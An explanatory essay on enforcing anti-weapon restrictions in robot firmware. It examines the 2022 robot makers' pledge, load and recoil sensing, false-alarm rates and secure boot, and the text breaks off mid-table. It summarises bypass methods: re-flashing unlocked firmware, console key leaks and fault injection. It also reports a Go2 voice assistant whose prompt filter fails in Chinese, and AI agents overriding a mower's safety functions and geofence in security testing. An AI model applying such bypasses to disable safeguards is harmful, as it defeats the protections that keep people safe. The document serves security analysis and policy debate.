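# Can Weapons Restrictions Be Enforced in Robot Firmware?

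## The pledge, the robot's software, and the owner as the attacker

A weapons restriction is any feature meant to stop people from using a robot or drone as a weapon or making it carry one. Whether such restrictions can be enforced has become a practical question now that almost anyone can buy a legged robot that climbs stairs and crosses rough ground. Some of these robots have four legs and are roughly the size of a dog, and more recent ones are humanoid. One place to put a restriction is the firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its processors and directly controls its hardware. Firmware already limits how fast these robots walk and how hard their joints push, so a weapons restriction might be added as another setting. However, the buyer owns the hardware and can often replace, patch or bypass its software.

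### What six robot makers promised

On October 6, 2022, six robotics companies published an open letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged robot Spot, led the effort. The other signers were Agility Robotics, which builds a two-legged robot for moving goods; ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots; Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of research vehicles; Open Robotics, which maintains the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software tools that much of the field builds on; and Unitree Robotics, a Hangzhou company that sells robot dogs for a small fraction of Spot's price.

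A series of viral videos prompted the letter. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) describes high-powered guns strapped onto legged robots, sometimes with details of the retrofit, and notes that some of the robots came from companies that had now signed the letter.

Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* includes the full text of the pledge, which makes some commitments more firmly than others. The signers say flatly that they will not weaponize their own "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for them, and will not support others in doing so. They will review customers' intended uses, but only "when possible". On technology, they pledge "to explore the development of technological features that could mitigate or reduce" the risks, which does not commit them to shipping any such features.

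The signers also wrote that they take no issue with "existing technologies that nations and their government agencies use" for defence and law enforcement. Vice called this exemption a hedge and objected that those existing technologies are a key part of the problem. The wording leaves open whether a signer could sell a robot to an army that intends to arm it. Boston Dynamics, at least, does not seem to read it as allowing such a sale. Its ethical principles welcome government customers so long as their work stays within its terms of use, which prohibit weaponization. Any maker that did want to let governments arm its robots would need a restriction that can be turned off, and would have to prevent everyone else from turning it off.

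Two days after the letter came out, Slayton (2022) wrote in *Companies behind robot dogs asks countries not to arm the robot dogs* that it was unclear what the promised features would be. That is still unclear four years later, and no anti-weapon feature from Boston Dynamics or Unitree is publicly known. The other four signers may have worked on such features with less publicity.

The two companies' safeguards are mostly written terms and promises. In its account of the pledge, Boston Dynamics cites conversations with customers before and after a sale, and terms of sale that forbid using its products as weapons. It promises "appropriate measures" if someone uses a robot for harm, but doesn't name any. It has also turned to legislators. IoT World Today's *Boston Dynamics’ Brendan Schulman on AI-enabled Robot Ethics* (2024) mentions bills on armed general-purpose robots in three US states.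 Unitree prohibits unauthorised disassembly and modification of its robot dogs and has buyers promise not to use them for terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or military purposes "that jeopardize national security and interests". That list does not mention a private buyer who mounts a gun, though a general promise of legitimate use may cover the case.

Such terms have a poor record so far. Some months before the letter, a Unitree Go1 was seen in Russia with a rocket launcher on its back, and the company told the South China Morning Post that it could not trace how the robot got there. It blamed resellers, and a seller's customer review covers only the first buyer. Armed Unitree robots kept appearing after the company signed. US Marines armed one in November 2023. The research firm Kharon describes a Chinese military propaganda video from April 2025 in which a Unitree Go2 fires an automatic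 rifle, and an exercise that July with two Unitree dogs, one carrying a rifle and the other a rocket launcher. Unitree says it does not sell to China's military. Kharon could not establish how the army got the machines, though it found sales to several universities that do defence research.

Low prices and high sales volumes make the review harder still. Spot costs about $75,000, according to Kharon, and a company can afford to interview the buyer at that price. The Go2 costs $1,600 (Martina, 2026, *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*). Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025 (China Daily, 2026, *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*). Tens of thousands of robots are already in owners' hands, and any new feature can reach them only as a software update.

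The pledge's scope is also uncertain. In October 2026 Unitree advertised a humanoid "bodyguard", the H2-X. Landymore (2026), in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot*, describes a promotional video in which the robot punches a dent in a car door and scares off an actor playing a man with a knife. It is unclear how Unitree intends buyers to use the robot, and its moves in the video may be remote-controlled or scripted. But the letter is mostly about people attaching weapons to robots, and the H2-X can hurt somebody without one.

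### From the motors to the vendor's servers

Whether a restriction can hold depends on where in the robot it is implemented. A modern legged robot contains several computers and relies on others outside its body. The Go2 is a good example because *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a security study, mapped its parts.

When the owner taps "walk forward" on a phone, the app sends the command over a wireless link to the robot's main computer. The main computer works out which leg should move when, and sends each joint a target position many times a second. A motor controller turns each target into electric current. For a more complicated request, such as walking to the far door and back, a more powerful computer first has to recognise the door and plan a route. Vendors' servers record which account owns which robot and send out new software.

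| Layer | What it does | How far an owner can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Motor controllers | Set the current in each joint's motor | Inside the body: the owner must open the machine or go through the main computer |
| Main computer | Keeps balance, produces the gait, applies limits | Through the vendor's programming interface, or by replacing the firmware if no lock prevents it |
| Planning or AI computer | Interprets camera and laser data, plans routes, runs trained models | Often open by design to the owner's own programs |
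| Phone or tablet app | Sends commands, shows video | Runs on a device the owner controls |
| Vendor's servers | Hold accounts, issue updates and licences | Out of reach, but the owner can keep the robot offline |

Much of this reach is deliberate, because universities and businesses buy these robots to program them and attach equipment to them. Boston Dynamics' *Concepts* explains that programs controlling Spot can run on a tablet, a laptop, a distant server or a device on the robot's back. Such a device is usually called a payload, which means anything mounted on or carried by a robot that is not part of the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Payload Developer Guide* uses the word for any device attached to Spot, and describes mounting rails and two ports that supply power and data. The rails and ports, which are there for cameras, gas sensors and extra computers, are a large part of what the customer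 pays for.

According to Boston Dynamics' *Payload Software Interface*, a payload can register itself with Spot when it powers on, but an administrator must then accept it at the robot's console. This step prevents a stranger's device from joining the robot unnoticed. It doesn't block a device the owner wants, because the administrator works for the owner.

Owners can also change a robot's software when it isn't locked. Huang and colleagues found that a person with physical access to a Go2 could, without any authorisation, copy the firmware off its main computer and re-flash it, overwriting the stored firmware with an altered version. The owner of such a robot could remove a weapons rule stored in the main computer at any time.

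An owner who wants different software also needs a source for it. This could be the vendor's firmware with a few instructions changed, or a fork, which is an independently maintained copy of a program's source code that its holder can change at will. Anyone may fork ROS, and when Open Robotics signed the letter, it conceded in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) that its permissive licences make limiting weapon use "difficult, if not impossible". Commercial robots tend to mix open and closed code. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart Unitree's G1 humanoid and found that it combines open-source communication software, including ROS 2, with the company's own control programs.

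Mayoral-Vilches also found that the G1 maintains a persistent connection to outside servers, and Unitree advertises continuous over-the-air software updates. Mayoral-Vilches was worried about the buyer's privacy, but the connection is also the vendor's best remaining means of imposing a weapons restriction on a robot it has already sold, because it could send new rules over it. This works only while the robot stays connected.

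### An adversary with a receipt

In computer security, the manufacturer normally tries to protect the owner from outsiders who want to steal or damage what the owner has. Most of the ten flaws that Huang and colleagues reported in the Go2 involve such outsiders. Some would let a stranger within Bluetooth range impersonate the official app. Others would let a malicious program on the owner's phone send the robot commands, or let an attacker claim somebody else's robot. The remedies, which are also meant to stop outsiders, are secret keys unique to each robot, proof of identity on both sides of a connection, and better checks on who owns the machine.

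Those remedies do almost nothing to enforce a weapons restriction, because the vendor must now keep out the customer. A robot that accepts commands only from its rightful owner, over a link that nobody can intercept, will still carry a rifle if the owner has mounted one.

Huang and colleagues worry that an intruder could use the flaw in the Go2's firmware storage to plant hidden software that the owner could not detect. A firmware lock would address this, and it would also help a vendor enforce a weapons restriction. The owner can safely hold the key to a lock meant to keep intruders out, but a weapons restriction needs a lock that the owner cannot open, on a machine the owner has paid for. Game console makers have used such locks for decades, and customers have kept breaking them.

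The owner has advantages that few outside attackers have. Owners can switch the robot off, open it, measure it and keep it away from any network. They can work on it every weekend for a year without setting off an alarm. They can use any tools they can afford, and if they ruin one $1,600 robot, they can order another. These advantages don't guarantee success, but they make a defence much less effective if it relies on the attacker being hurried, distant or afraid of discovery.

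However, owners differ greatly in what they can do, and a restriction that is useless against one may work quite well against another. This section distinguishes four kinds of owner.

The casual buyer uses the robot more or less as sold. They can install an app, follow a video and strap something to a flat surface, but they do not write firmware or open the case. Those skills are currently enough to arm a robot dog crudely. Slayton observed that many of these machines are made to carry things, so attaching a weapon to one is not especially hard.

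Skilled hobbyists can program, solder and read circuit diagrams, and they enjoy the puzzle. They have limited money and patience to spend on it. They also publish what they find, often for reasons unrelated to weapons, such as repairing a robot or running their own software on it.

An organised group, such as a criminal gang, a militia or a terrorist organisation, has several people, a budget and a purpose. It can buy spare robots to experiment on, or hire the hobbyist. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, note that the Islamic State has adapted commercial drones and open-source software for years, partly to get around no-fly zones. They judge that a home-made mobile weapon, built from open designs and off-the-shelf parts, is now "within the reach of any motivated individual or group". If they are right, a group that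 can't break the locks on one maker's robot can build its own.

A state can do all of this, and it can also buy directly from a manufacturer, commission a version without the restriction, or compel a vendor within its borders to supply one. The strength of the restriction hardly matters if the state can make the vendor remove it. The state can also stop the vendor from talking about it. A RAND researcher told Kharon that under Chinese rules introduced in March 2025, Unitree could not lawfully disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots.

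Methods for removing restrictions spread mostly from more skilled owners to less skilled ones. Once a hobbyist has worked out how to remove a restriction and packaged the result, a casual buyer may only need to download it. A lock's strength against the least skilled owners therefore depends heavily on whether someone more skilled has published a way around it.

### Rules and properties

A vendor-enforced rule is a restriction that holds only while the vendor's software, or the vendor's willingness to enforce it, stays in place. For example, a vendor might use the main computer's firmware to limit a robot to one metre per second when its motors can reach three. The limit works on every robot that runs that firmware, but an owner can restore the full speed by re-flashing the main computer with a version that lacks the limit.

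A property that survives modification is a limit that still holds after the owner has changed any software and any part within reach. Suppose this time that the motors themselves cannot turn fast enough to carry the robot beyond one metre per second. A spinning electric motor generates a voltage of its own, which opposes the battery's. The faster the motor turns, the larger this opposing voltage grows, until the two nearly cancel and no current is left to drive the motor faster. The top speed is roughly V/k, where V is the battery's voltage and k is a constant set by the motor's magnets and windings. New firmware changes neither number. (Some controllers can get extra speed by weakening the motor's magnetic field, at a cost in turning force, so a careful designer would leave a margin.)

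What is "within reach" in that definition depends on the owner, so the same limit can survive modification by some owners but not others. For example, removing a robot dog's speed limit may require buying and fitting twelve replacement motors. A casual buyer will not do that, but a hobbyist might, and an organised group certainly could.

The measures that Boston Dynamics and Unitree have in place fall on the weak side of this division. Unitree's ban on modification is a contract term that no mechanism enforces. Boston Dynamics does enforce a rule on Spot, though it is unrelated to weapons. According to the *Spot Release Notes*, programs can control the robot's individual joints only if it has a special licence installed. Righetti and Boulanin mention that a vendor can also revoke access or withhold updates from a customer who misuses a machine, as Boston Dynamics already does to some extent.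 This too works only as long as the robot depends on the vendor.

Nobody seems to have proposed a weapons restriction as solid as the slow motor, partly for a physical reason. A motor's design limits how fast it can turn, but strapping a rifle to a robot's back doesn't change any of the motors. The rifle just adds a few kilograms of load to the legs, much as a camera and its battery would.

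## What a robot can detect about being armed

Firmware can block only what it can recognise. A robot can measure a few kilograms on its back, but no sensor directly detects whether the robot is armed. A designer would have to infer that from signals the robot already has: weight, motor current, jolts, camera images, traffic on the payload port, location, speed and the user's account. For each of these signals, some legitimate job produces much the same reading as a weapon.

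### Weight, effort and impact

Weight is the most promising signal, because robots already estimate it to move well. The simplest case is a hovering drone. Its propellers must push up exactly as hard as gravity pulls down, so its mass is the thrust divided by gravitational acceleration (about 9.8 m/s²). *Concurrent Learning-Based Inertial Parameter Estimation and Control of Quadrotors* (2026) derives this result and notes that the mass "can be easily identified during hover". The estimates are decent but not exact. In *Online parameter estimation for the Crazyflie quadcopter through an EM algorithm* (2026), the estimated mass of a 180-gram quadcopter was between 1.39% and 8.1% too high.

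A legged robot can weigh itself through its motors. The current in each motor indicates the joint's torque, or turning force, and firmware can use the leg's geometry to convert the torques into a force at the foot. The forces at the four feet add up to m(a + g), where m is the total mass and a is the body's upward acceleration. When the robot stands still, a is zero, so firmware can divide the total force by g and subtract the robot's own mass to get the load. Comparing the forces at the feet also shows where the load sits, because a weight over the shoulders presses harder on the front legs. Stark, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive hierarchical control framework for quadrupedal robots in planetary exploration*, built this calculation into a walking controller and ran it on a Unitree Go2 and a robot of their own. Their method normally cannot find the height of the center of mass,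 because gravity pulls straight down and the feet therefore carry the same forces on level ground whether a load lies flat or stands on a mast.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction*, tested how well a robot can sense a load without force sensors. They put a 5 kg dumbbell on a standing Unitree Go1, which weighs roughly 12 kg. From a fraction of a second of joint and motion data, a neural network estimated the downward force at 45.9 newtons, 6.3% below the true value of 49. Its estimates of sideways pulls were off by 3.2% and 11.3%. The robot was standing on a flat floor for all of these readings, and walking over rubble would surely make them less accurate. Still, errors of this size are too small to mask the weight of a rifle.

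A robot cannot identify a load from its weight alone. Wang and colleagues note that their estimator "does not classify loading as a payload or a human", and that terrain, foot contact and motor behaviour can all cause errors in its estimates. Latin America Reports' *Drone attacks increasingly affect civilians in Colombia’s conflict* describes military videos that purportedly show rebels practising with small commercial drones, in some cases using bags of sugar to test the take-off load. A drone's weight estimate would be the same for the sugar as for a bomb of equal mass.

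A robot's weight and balance can also change without a weapon. In *Physically-Consistent Parameter Identification of Robots in Contact*, Khorshidi, Dawood and colleagues (2024) identified the mass and balance of Boston Dynamics' Spot from joint measurements alone, partly because real robots differ from their design files, for instance after someone adds wiring and sensors. The planetary robots that Stark and colleagues have in mind change weight during ordinary work, as they collect samples and set down instruments.

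Motor current alone can also serve as a signal, since it measures how hard the machine is working. A heavy load raises it, but so does a steep slope or a stiff joint. On a drone, a chipped propeller has to spin faster to produce the same lift, much as a healthy one does under a heavier load. *Machine Learning for UAV Propeller Fault Detection* (2023) notes this resemblance when discussing a test that raised the drone's payload from 1.5 kg to 1.95 kg. Wind interferes too. In *Wind Gust Detection using Physical Sensors in Quadcopters* (2019), a drone's ordinary motion sensors picked up the breeze from a household fan. A model trained to detect wind direction on one drone worked less well on others, which suggests that a vendor could not simply tune a detector on one machine and ship it to all of them.

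In *Feeling Through the Load*, Mehta, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot could work out what was causing a force in a simple case. Their Go2 carried a loose load, and its software had to distinguish a person pushing the load from the load sliding about. This is much easier than telling whether the load is a gun. In simulation, the software recovered about 89% of the push's strength and reacted within a fifth of a second. On the real robot, with a 4 kg load, the researchers had no true force readings to compare against. But when the robot walked a straight line with nobody pushing, it strayed 4.5 cm from its path on average, against 2.5 cm for a controller with no force estimate. Mehta and colleagues suspect that the software was responding to the load's own movement, which would make these small false alarms.

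Recoil is more specific to guns than weight is. A shot jolts the robot, and a robot can measure jolts quite precisely. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) reports locating a collision anywhere along a robot's leg to within a few millimetres, though with sensors that most commercial robots lack. *Simultaneous Collision Detection and Force Estimation for Dynamic Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) explains that detecting collisions is harder on legged machines than on fixed arms because walking is itself a series of deliberate impacts. A missed stair, a hop off a kerb and the water jet that some bomb-disposal robots fire at suspicious packages also jolt the robot. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a robot can identify gunfire using its own motion sensors. Even a perfect recoil detector would respond only after the first shot. A drone that drops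 a munition produces a sudden loss of weight instead of recoil, but this also happens when a drone delivers a parcel.

### Images, ports, places and people

A robot's cameras could in principle show the weapon itself, but they generally face the ground and the path ahead, so a load on the robot's back may never appear in the images. There is little research on recognising payloads, and most of it relies on observing the machine from outside. According to *DroneGround* (2026), most existing systems classify payloads from a fixed list of types, and one distinguishes only between loaded and unloaded drones. Public image collections are so scarce that *DroneGround* generates its own training pictures from 3D models. Even with a good view of its own back, a robot would still have to distinguish a gun barrel from a drill, a spray lance or a survey instrument in a tube.

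The payload port carries the data an attached device sends and receives. A device that registers with the robot supplies its own description, and later traffic may show that something has switched on or opened. A release command looks the same whether the device is holding a first-aid kit, a water sampler or a grenade.

Outdoors, a drone can easily use a satellite fix to detect that it is above an airport or a prison, but a contractor's drone inspecting runway lights also flies over the airport. Speed is even easier to measure but less informative. A robot running towards a person might be attacking or bringing a defibrillator, and a robot with a rifle on its back can shoot while standing still.

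The user's identity is a signal about the person rather than the machine. An account shows whose login is in use, but someone else may be holding the controller. A user with no history might look suspicious but is nearly always a student or a small business.

Other researchers have put the sensor outside the machine. Ibrahim, Sciancalepore and Di Pietro (2020), in *Noise2Weight*, recorded the noise of a commercial drone and identified the weight class of its payload from a quarter of a second of sound with at least 98% accuracy. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) notes that such results usually apply to one drone model, and cites work in which accuracy fell to 70% at a distance of 100 metres. For radar, *Drone Carry-on Weight and Wind Flow Assessment via Micro-Doppler Analysis* (2025) reports that there was still no reliable way to estimate payload. Like the drone's own sensors,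 an external microphone measures the payload's weight but not its purpose. The drone's owner can't re-flash the microphone as they could the firmware, but it can only alert somebody and can't ground the drone.

### The independent payload

A robot's payload port provides information about a payload only if the payload uses it. An independent payload has its own power and control link and exchanges no data with the robot. The person driving the robot, or someone else, can operate the payload separately, so the robot receives only commands to walk, turn and stop. Even if the firmware is unmodified and working correctly, it may have nothing to refuse.

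This is a more basic problem than a weak lock. A stronger lock makes the firmware harder to change, but the owner of an independent payload doesn't need to change it. Even a casual buyer can therefore get past a restriction that depends on the port. The only signals left are ambiguous ones such as weight, balance and jolts.

Colombia offers a partial example. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported in June that the Colombian army had acquired 3,744 grenades made to fall from drones, and that it drops them from off-the-shelf DJI Matrice 300 RTK quadcopters, a Chinese model that companies also use to inspect power lines and map construction sites. The purchase is well supported. *Colombia acquires nearly 4,000 UAV-dropped aerial grenades*, Saumeth Cadavid's report for the defence publisher Janes, cites army documents, and a source at the state arms maker Indumil confirmed that the grenades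 are in service with the army's drone battalion. That report doesn't name the drone model, so only DroneXL identifies it as the Matrice. Neither report mentions any change to the drones' firmware, and whether the army made one is not publicly known.

It may not have needed to. DroneXL reports that the Matrice can carry about 2.7 kg and has modular mounting points for swapping cameras and sensors. Army Recognition's *Indumil presents GADCI drone grenade and SLAGA pod for precision strikes* says that Indumil put the release function in the grenade pod rather than the drone, so the pod could in theory fit different kinds of aircraft. The pod does connect to the drone electrically, so it isn't fully independent. But a drone that accepts other companies' equipment has no obvious way to distinguish this pod from a parcel carrier.

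Guerrillas and cartels already fly the same model as the army, according to DroneXL. ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026) cites a think-tank count of 323 drone attacks by armed groups in Colombia between January and September 2026, almost twice as many as in the same months of 2025. If DJI wanted to stop the guerrillas without stopping power-line inspectors, the drone's sensors would provide very little information to tell them apart. They would provide none to tell guerrillas from soldiers, because their grenades can weigh the same.

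### Uses and proxies

Boston Dynamics' terms of sale forbid customers to use its robots "to harm or intimidate any person or animal". This is a contractual restriction on use, and it directly forbids what the company wants to prevent. A proxy restriction forbids something that is easier to measure and tends to go along with the harm. A ban on flying near airports is a proxy restriction, since most flights near an airport would hurt nobody.

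*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) argues for AI that monitors a weapon and blocks wrongful uses of it. Such an AI would have to establish, for any person at any moment, what that person intends and whether the act is permissible. The paper responds to the objection that hackers could discard the AI by saying that engineers could build the ethical controls into hardware that nobody can alter, though it grants that this needs a longer discussion. Unalterable hardware would prevent tampering, but it would not make the operator's intentions any easier to detect. A robot dog walking up to a man in a dark building could be there to rescue him or to threaten him.

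Existing products restrict proxies for harmful use. A geofence compares a drone's position with a map and stops it from operating in listed places. A speed limit compares the robot's speed with a maximum. Spot allows control of individual joints only if a licence is installed. Engineers can write each of these rules down exactly, test it before the robot ships and predict when it will apply, which they cannot do for a rule such as "do not harm anyone". Software that looks for gun shapes in 3D-printer files also relies on a proxy. Training a robot's AI model to refuse harmful requests is an attempt to restrict the use more directly, by judging what the user asks for.

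A proxy matches the harm poorly because it blocks some harmless uses and allows some harmful ones. A geofence around an airport can stop a contractor from inspecting the lights there, but it does not stop a drone from dropping a grenade on a village far from any airport.

A robot dog's firmware could use the weight of its load as a proxy for being armed. A ban on any load above three kilograms would catch most rifles, but also much of the equipment that customers buy these robots to carry. Undeclared weight would be a better proxy. The robot could compare the weight it senses with the total weight of its registered payloads, and refuse to walk if the two differ. This would probably stop somebody who straps on a gun without knowing that payloads must be registered. It would also stop a technician who has added a spare battery, or a robot that is covered in mud. And an owner could get around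 the rule by registering a four-kilogram gun as a camera, because the firmware can only check the payload's weight.

### Fifty armed robots in 100,000

Suppose a vendor builds a good weapon detector anyway. The numbers here are invented, but the problem they show would affect almost any real detector. Of 100,000 robots in use, 50 are armed. The detector catches 95% of the armed robots and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

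- Armed robots flagged: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5
- Unarmed robots flagged: 0.01 × 99,950 = 999.5
- Share of alarms that are correct: 47.5 / (47.5 + 999.5) ≈ 4.5%

The vendor gets about 1,000 false alarms and 47 or 48 true ones, so more than 95 of every 100 flagged owners have done nothing wrong. Even if the detector caught all 50 armed robots, only 4.8% of its alarms would be correct. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are about 2,000 unarmed robots for every armed one, so only lowering the false-alarm rate would help much.

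| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5,000 | 47 or 48 | 0.9% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 47 or 48 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47 or 48 | 32% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 47 or 48 | 83% |

For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one unarmed robot in 2,100. Nobody seems to have published a false-alarm rate for detecting weapons from a robot's own sensors. The nearest result is for an easier task, in which Ibrahim and colleagues used an outside microphone and got the weight class wrong up to one time in 50.

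The example also understates false alarms because it checks each robot only once, while a real detector would keep checking. If an unarmed robot had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm every day, about 26% of unarmed robots would set one off within 30 days (1 − 0.99³⁰). Real errors would probably not be independent but would cluster on robots with heavy or unusual equipment. Most owners would then be unaffected, while a few would find their robots close to unusable.

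Many of the few robots shut down by mistake would be doing the work their makers are proudest of. Boston Dynamics lists search and rescue, hazardous gas detection, the investigation of suspicious packages and the inspection of unexploded ordnance among Spot's jobs. Robots on such jobs carry unusual loads over rough ground, and some spend their day looking at real bombs, which could confuse a camera-based detector. In a factory, a false shutdown might cause a missed inspection round and a call to the vendor. In a collapsed building, it could halt a search, block the only passage, and force someone to go in after a robot that was sent to keep people out. A drone shut down in flight would have to come down, possibly on somebody.

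A vendor could choose a milder response, such as a warning on the operator's screen or a report to the company. False alarms would do less harm, but an armed robot would keep walking, and the report would get through only if the robot were online. The vendor could instead give rescue teams a way to override the shutdown, but would have to keep the override from everyone else. Either way, a detector that mostly stops innocent people would give them a good reason to remove it, and some of them would know how to do so.

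## Signed firmware and secure boot, and how these locks fail

An owner can remove a weapons rule by re-flashing the robot, unless something prevents the robot from running altered firmware. The usual safeguard is secure boot, a start-up process in which each stage checks that the next has a valid signature from the vendor before running it. Secure boot can keep the vendor's weapon detector in place, but it doesn't make the detector more accurate.

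### How a chip checks its firmware

The vendor first makes two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret because that key can create signatures, but it can safely put the public key in every robot because that key can only check them. For each firmware version, the vendor computes a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. It then signs the hash with the private key and ships the signature with the firmware.

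The robot's main chip holds the public key in permanent memory, along with a small program that engineers call the boot ROM (for read-only memory). These two make up the root of trust, the unchangeable code and key in a chip from which secure boot starts. When the owner switches the robot on, the boot ROM runs before anything else. It loads the next program from ordinary storage, computes that program's hash afresh, and performs this check:

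Verify(public key, hash of firmware, signature) = true or false

The program runs if this check succeeds; otherwise, the start-up stops. The second program then checks the third in the same way, and so on up to the programs that make the robot walk. According to sergioprado.blog's *Breaking the console*, a history of games console security, the original Xbox of 2001 was one of the first major home consoles with a chain like this. Hidden code in one of its chips checked a loader, the loader checked the core of the operating system, and the operating system checked the software it loaded.

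Signatures do not expire, which creates a problem with old versions. Suppose version 3 of the firmware has a security flaw and version 4 fixes it. Version 3 still carries a perfectly valid signature, so an owner could put it back and use the flaw. To prevent this, the chip keeps a counter that can only go up, and the start-up code adds a condition:

Run the firmware only if Verify = true and version number ≥ counter

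The vendor also has to close the debug ports, which engineers use during development to read and change a chip's memory while it runs. An open port would let someone alter the program after it has passed the check.

If the signature check returns true, someone with the private key signed exactly this firmware, but the firmware may still be harmful or full of mistakes. The check runs only when the firmware loads, so it can't detect whether somebody later takes over the running program. It also can't detect whether the owner has changed a motor, unplugged a sensor or strapped a rifle to the robot's back.

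Firmware can pass the signature check without containing the weapons restriction. If a vendor signs a version without it, for an army or for its own test engineers, that version will pass on every robot with the same public key unless the vendor ties it to particular serial numbers. Without that limit, a single leaked copy could remove the restriction from every robot of that model.

### The Go2's open storage

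In December 2025, Huang and colleagues reported ten flaws in the Unitree Go2. They had examined every part of the system they could reach, recording the Bluetooth messages between phone and robot, intercepting network traffic, taking apart the phone app, sending altered requests to Unitree's servers and probing the ports on the robot's body.

| Flaw | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| 1. Every copy of the app contains the same encryption key | A stranger within Bluetooth range |
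| 2. The app's opening message to the robot never varies | A stranger within Bluetooth range |
| 3. Anyone with the shared key can recover the owner's Wi-Fi password | A stranger within Bluetooth range |
| 4. The app accepts any server as genuine | Someone who controls the network |
| 5. All robots share a factory login password | Anyone on the same network, including the owner |
| 6. The voice assistant rejects inappropriate prompts in English but not in Chinese | Anyone who talks to it |
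| 7. The app passes on commands from other apps | A malicious app on the owner's phone |
| 8. Strangers can claim a new or reset robot | A stranger who knows its serial number |
| 9. Strangers can cancel the owner's claim | A stranger who has copied earlier requests |
| 10. The main computer's storage is open to reading and writing | Anyone who has the robot in hand |

The fifth and tenth flaws matter most for a weapons restriction, because they also help the owner. The shared password gives full access to the running system, which is enough to change the control programs or switch off safety functions. (One summary in the study lists an insecure Wi-Fi setting as the fifth flaw instead.)

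The tenth flaw, the unprotected firmware storage mentioned earlier, is more fundamental. Copying the storage exposed credentials, control programs and cryptographic keys that an attacker could then study. The storage also accepted new contents, and the robot did not enforce secure boot, though the study does not describe a test in which a Go2 walked while running altered firmware.

Huang and colleagues recommend secure boot, a check on who may re-flash the robot, closed debug ports, and a block on reinstalling old firmware. They warn that without these measures, anyone who tampers with the firmware can easily bypass every protection that runs on top of it. Unitree could build the missing measures into new robots, but owners of robots already sold could avoid an update that adds them by staying offline.

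Public evidence about other robots is less complete. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes how AI agents attacked Unitree's G1 humanoid and a Hookii robotic lawn mower. Every G1 used the same encryption keys during set-up. These keys, combined with a flaw in how the robot handled Bluetooth commands, gave the agent full administrative control. On the mower, the agent found 38 vulnerabilities and used them to override the safety functions and the geofence. Shared credentials made at least 267 mowers accessible.

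Neither case shows whether the machine checks signatures at start-up, but an owner with full control of the running system may not need to defeat that check. The mower's geofence is also a small example of a vendor-enforced rule failing in practice, and a robot maker might try the same kind of restriction.

### How owners have broken console locks

Games consoles offer the best evidence on how long a lock can hold against a device's owner. Console makers often sell the hardware at a loss and earn their money on games, so they have a strong motive to stop owners from running copied games. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of a talk by Microsoft security engineer Tony Chen, compares securing a console to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory while keeping it easy to enter with the right key.

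Mistakes in the boot ROM are the hardest to repair, because nobody can rewrite it. Nintendo built its Switch console (2017) around a general-purpose Nvidia chip. In 2018, researchers disclosed that the chip's boot ROM mishandled USB data in recovery mode, which let outside code run before any signature check. Nintendo could not fix the consoles it had already sold and had to wait for a revised chip. sergioprado.blog mentions a similar flaw in the i.MX6, an NXP chip for embedded devices. Robot makers also buy general-purpose chips (the Go2's main computer uses one from Rockchip), so they inherit any mistakes in the chips' boot ROMs.

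A lock also fails if the private key gets out, which a vendor's mistake can cause without anyone stealing the key. Sony signed software for the PlayStation 3 (2006) with a method that needs a fresh random number for every signature. Each signature amounts to an equation with two unknowns, the private key and the random number. If the number changes each time, every signature adds a new unknown, and nobody can solve for the key. Sony used the same number every time, so two signatures gave two equations with the same two unknowns. In December 2010, a group of researchers showed that anyone could calculate the key from them. After the hacker George Hotz published the key, people could sign their own programs as if they were Sony, even though the Verify check worked correctly. Sony couldn't easily replace the key, because the consoles' root of trust depended on it.

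One attack on the Xbox 360 (2005) combined several small oversights. The console's protection against old versions was weak, so attackers could reinstall a system version with a known flaw. The start-up process never checked the firmware of a small management chip, although the main processor trusted that chip. A debug port also stayed open for a short time during start-up. Microsoft eventually stopped this attack with a software update that blocked the old version.

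Unprotected secondary processors could be a larger problem in robots, because robots have so many. A robot dog typically has twelve motorised joints with their own controllers, and more electronics for the battery and the radio. A signature check on the main computer's firmware doesn't cover any of these. If a vendor stores a speed limit in the motor controllers and leaves their firmware unsigned, an owner could change the limit without touching the main computer.

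Correctly signed programs can also contain mistakes. On the Nintendo Wii (2006), players ran their own software by loading a saved *Legend of Zelda* game in which the hero's horse had an overlong name. The game was correctly signed, but its programmers had not allowed for such a long name. A robot's signed control program has to read messages from phones, payloads and the owner's own software, and it could mishandle any of them. The vendor can usually fix such mistakes with an update, but an owner who finds them useful can decline it.

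Fault injection is a physical attack on the processor. A processor that briefly receives the wrong voltage or an irregular clock signal may skip an instruction or corrupt a result. If it skips the hash comparison, it runs firmware that should have failed the check. Some makers of unlicensed cartridges used a crude version against Nintendo's NES, whose lock was a chip rather than a signature check. Two hobbyists used a more precise version against the Xbox 360 in 2011. The equipment was cheap, and Microsoft could fix the weakness only by changing the hardware.

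### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Chen (2019) said in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that owners had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that the Xbox One had lasted almost six years. It went on to last much longer.

| Console and launch year | How the lock failed | Years from launch to this break |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation (1994) | Added chips imitated the signal of a genuine disc | Less than 1 |
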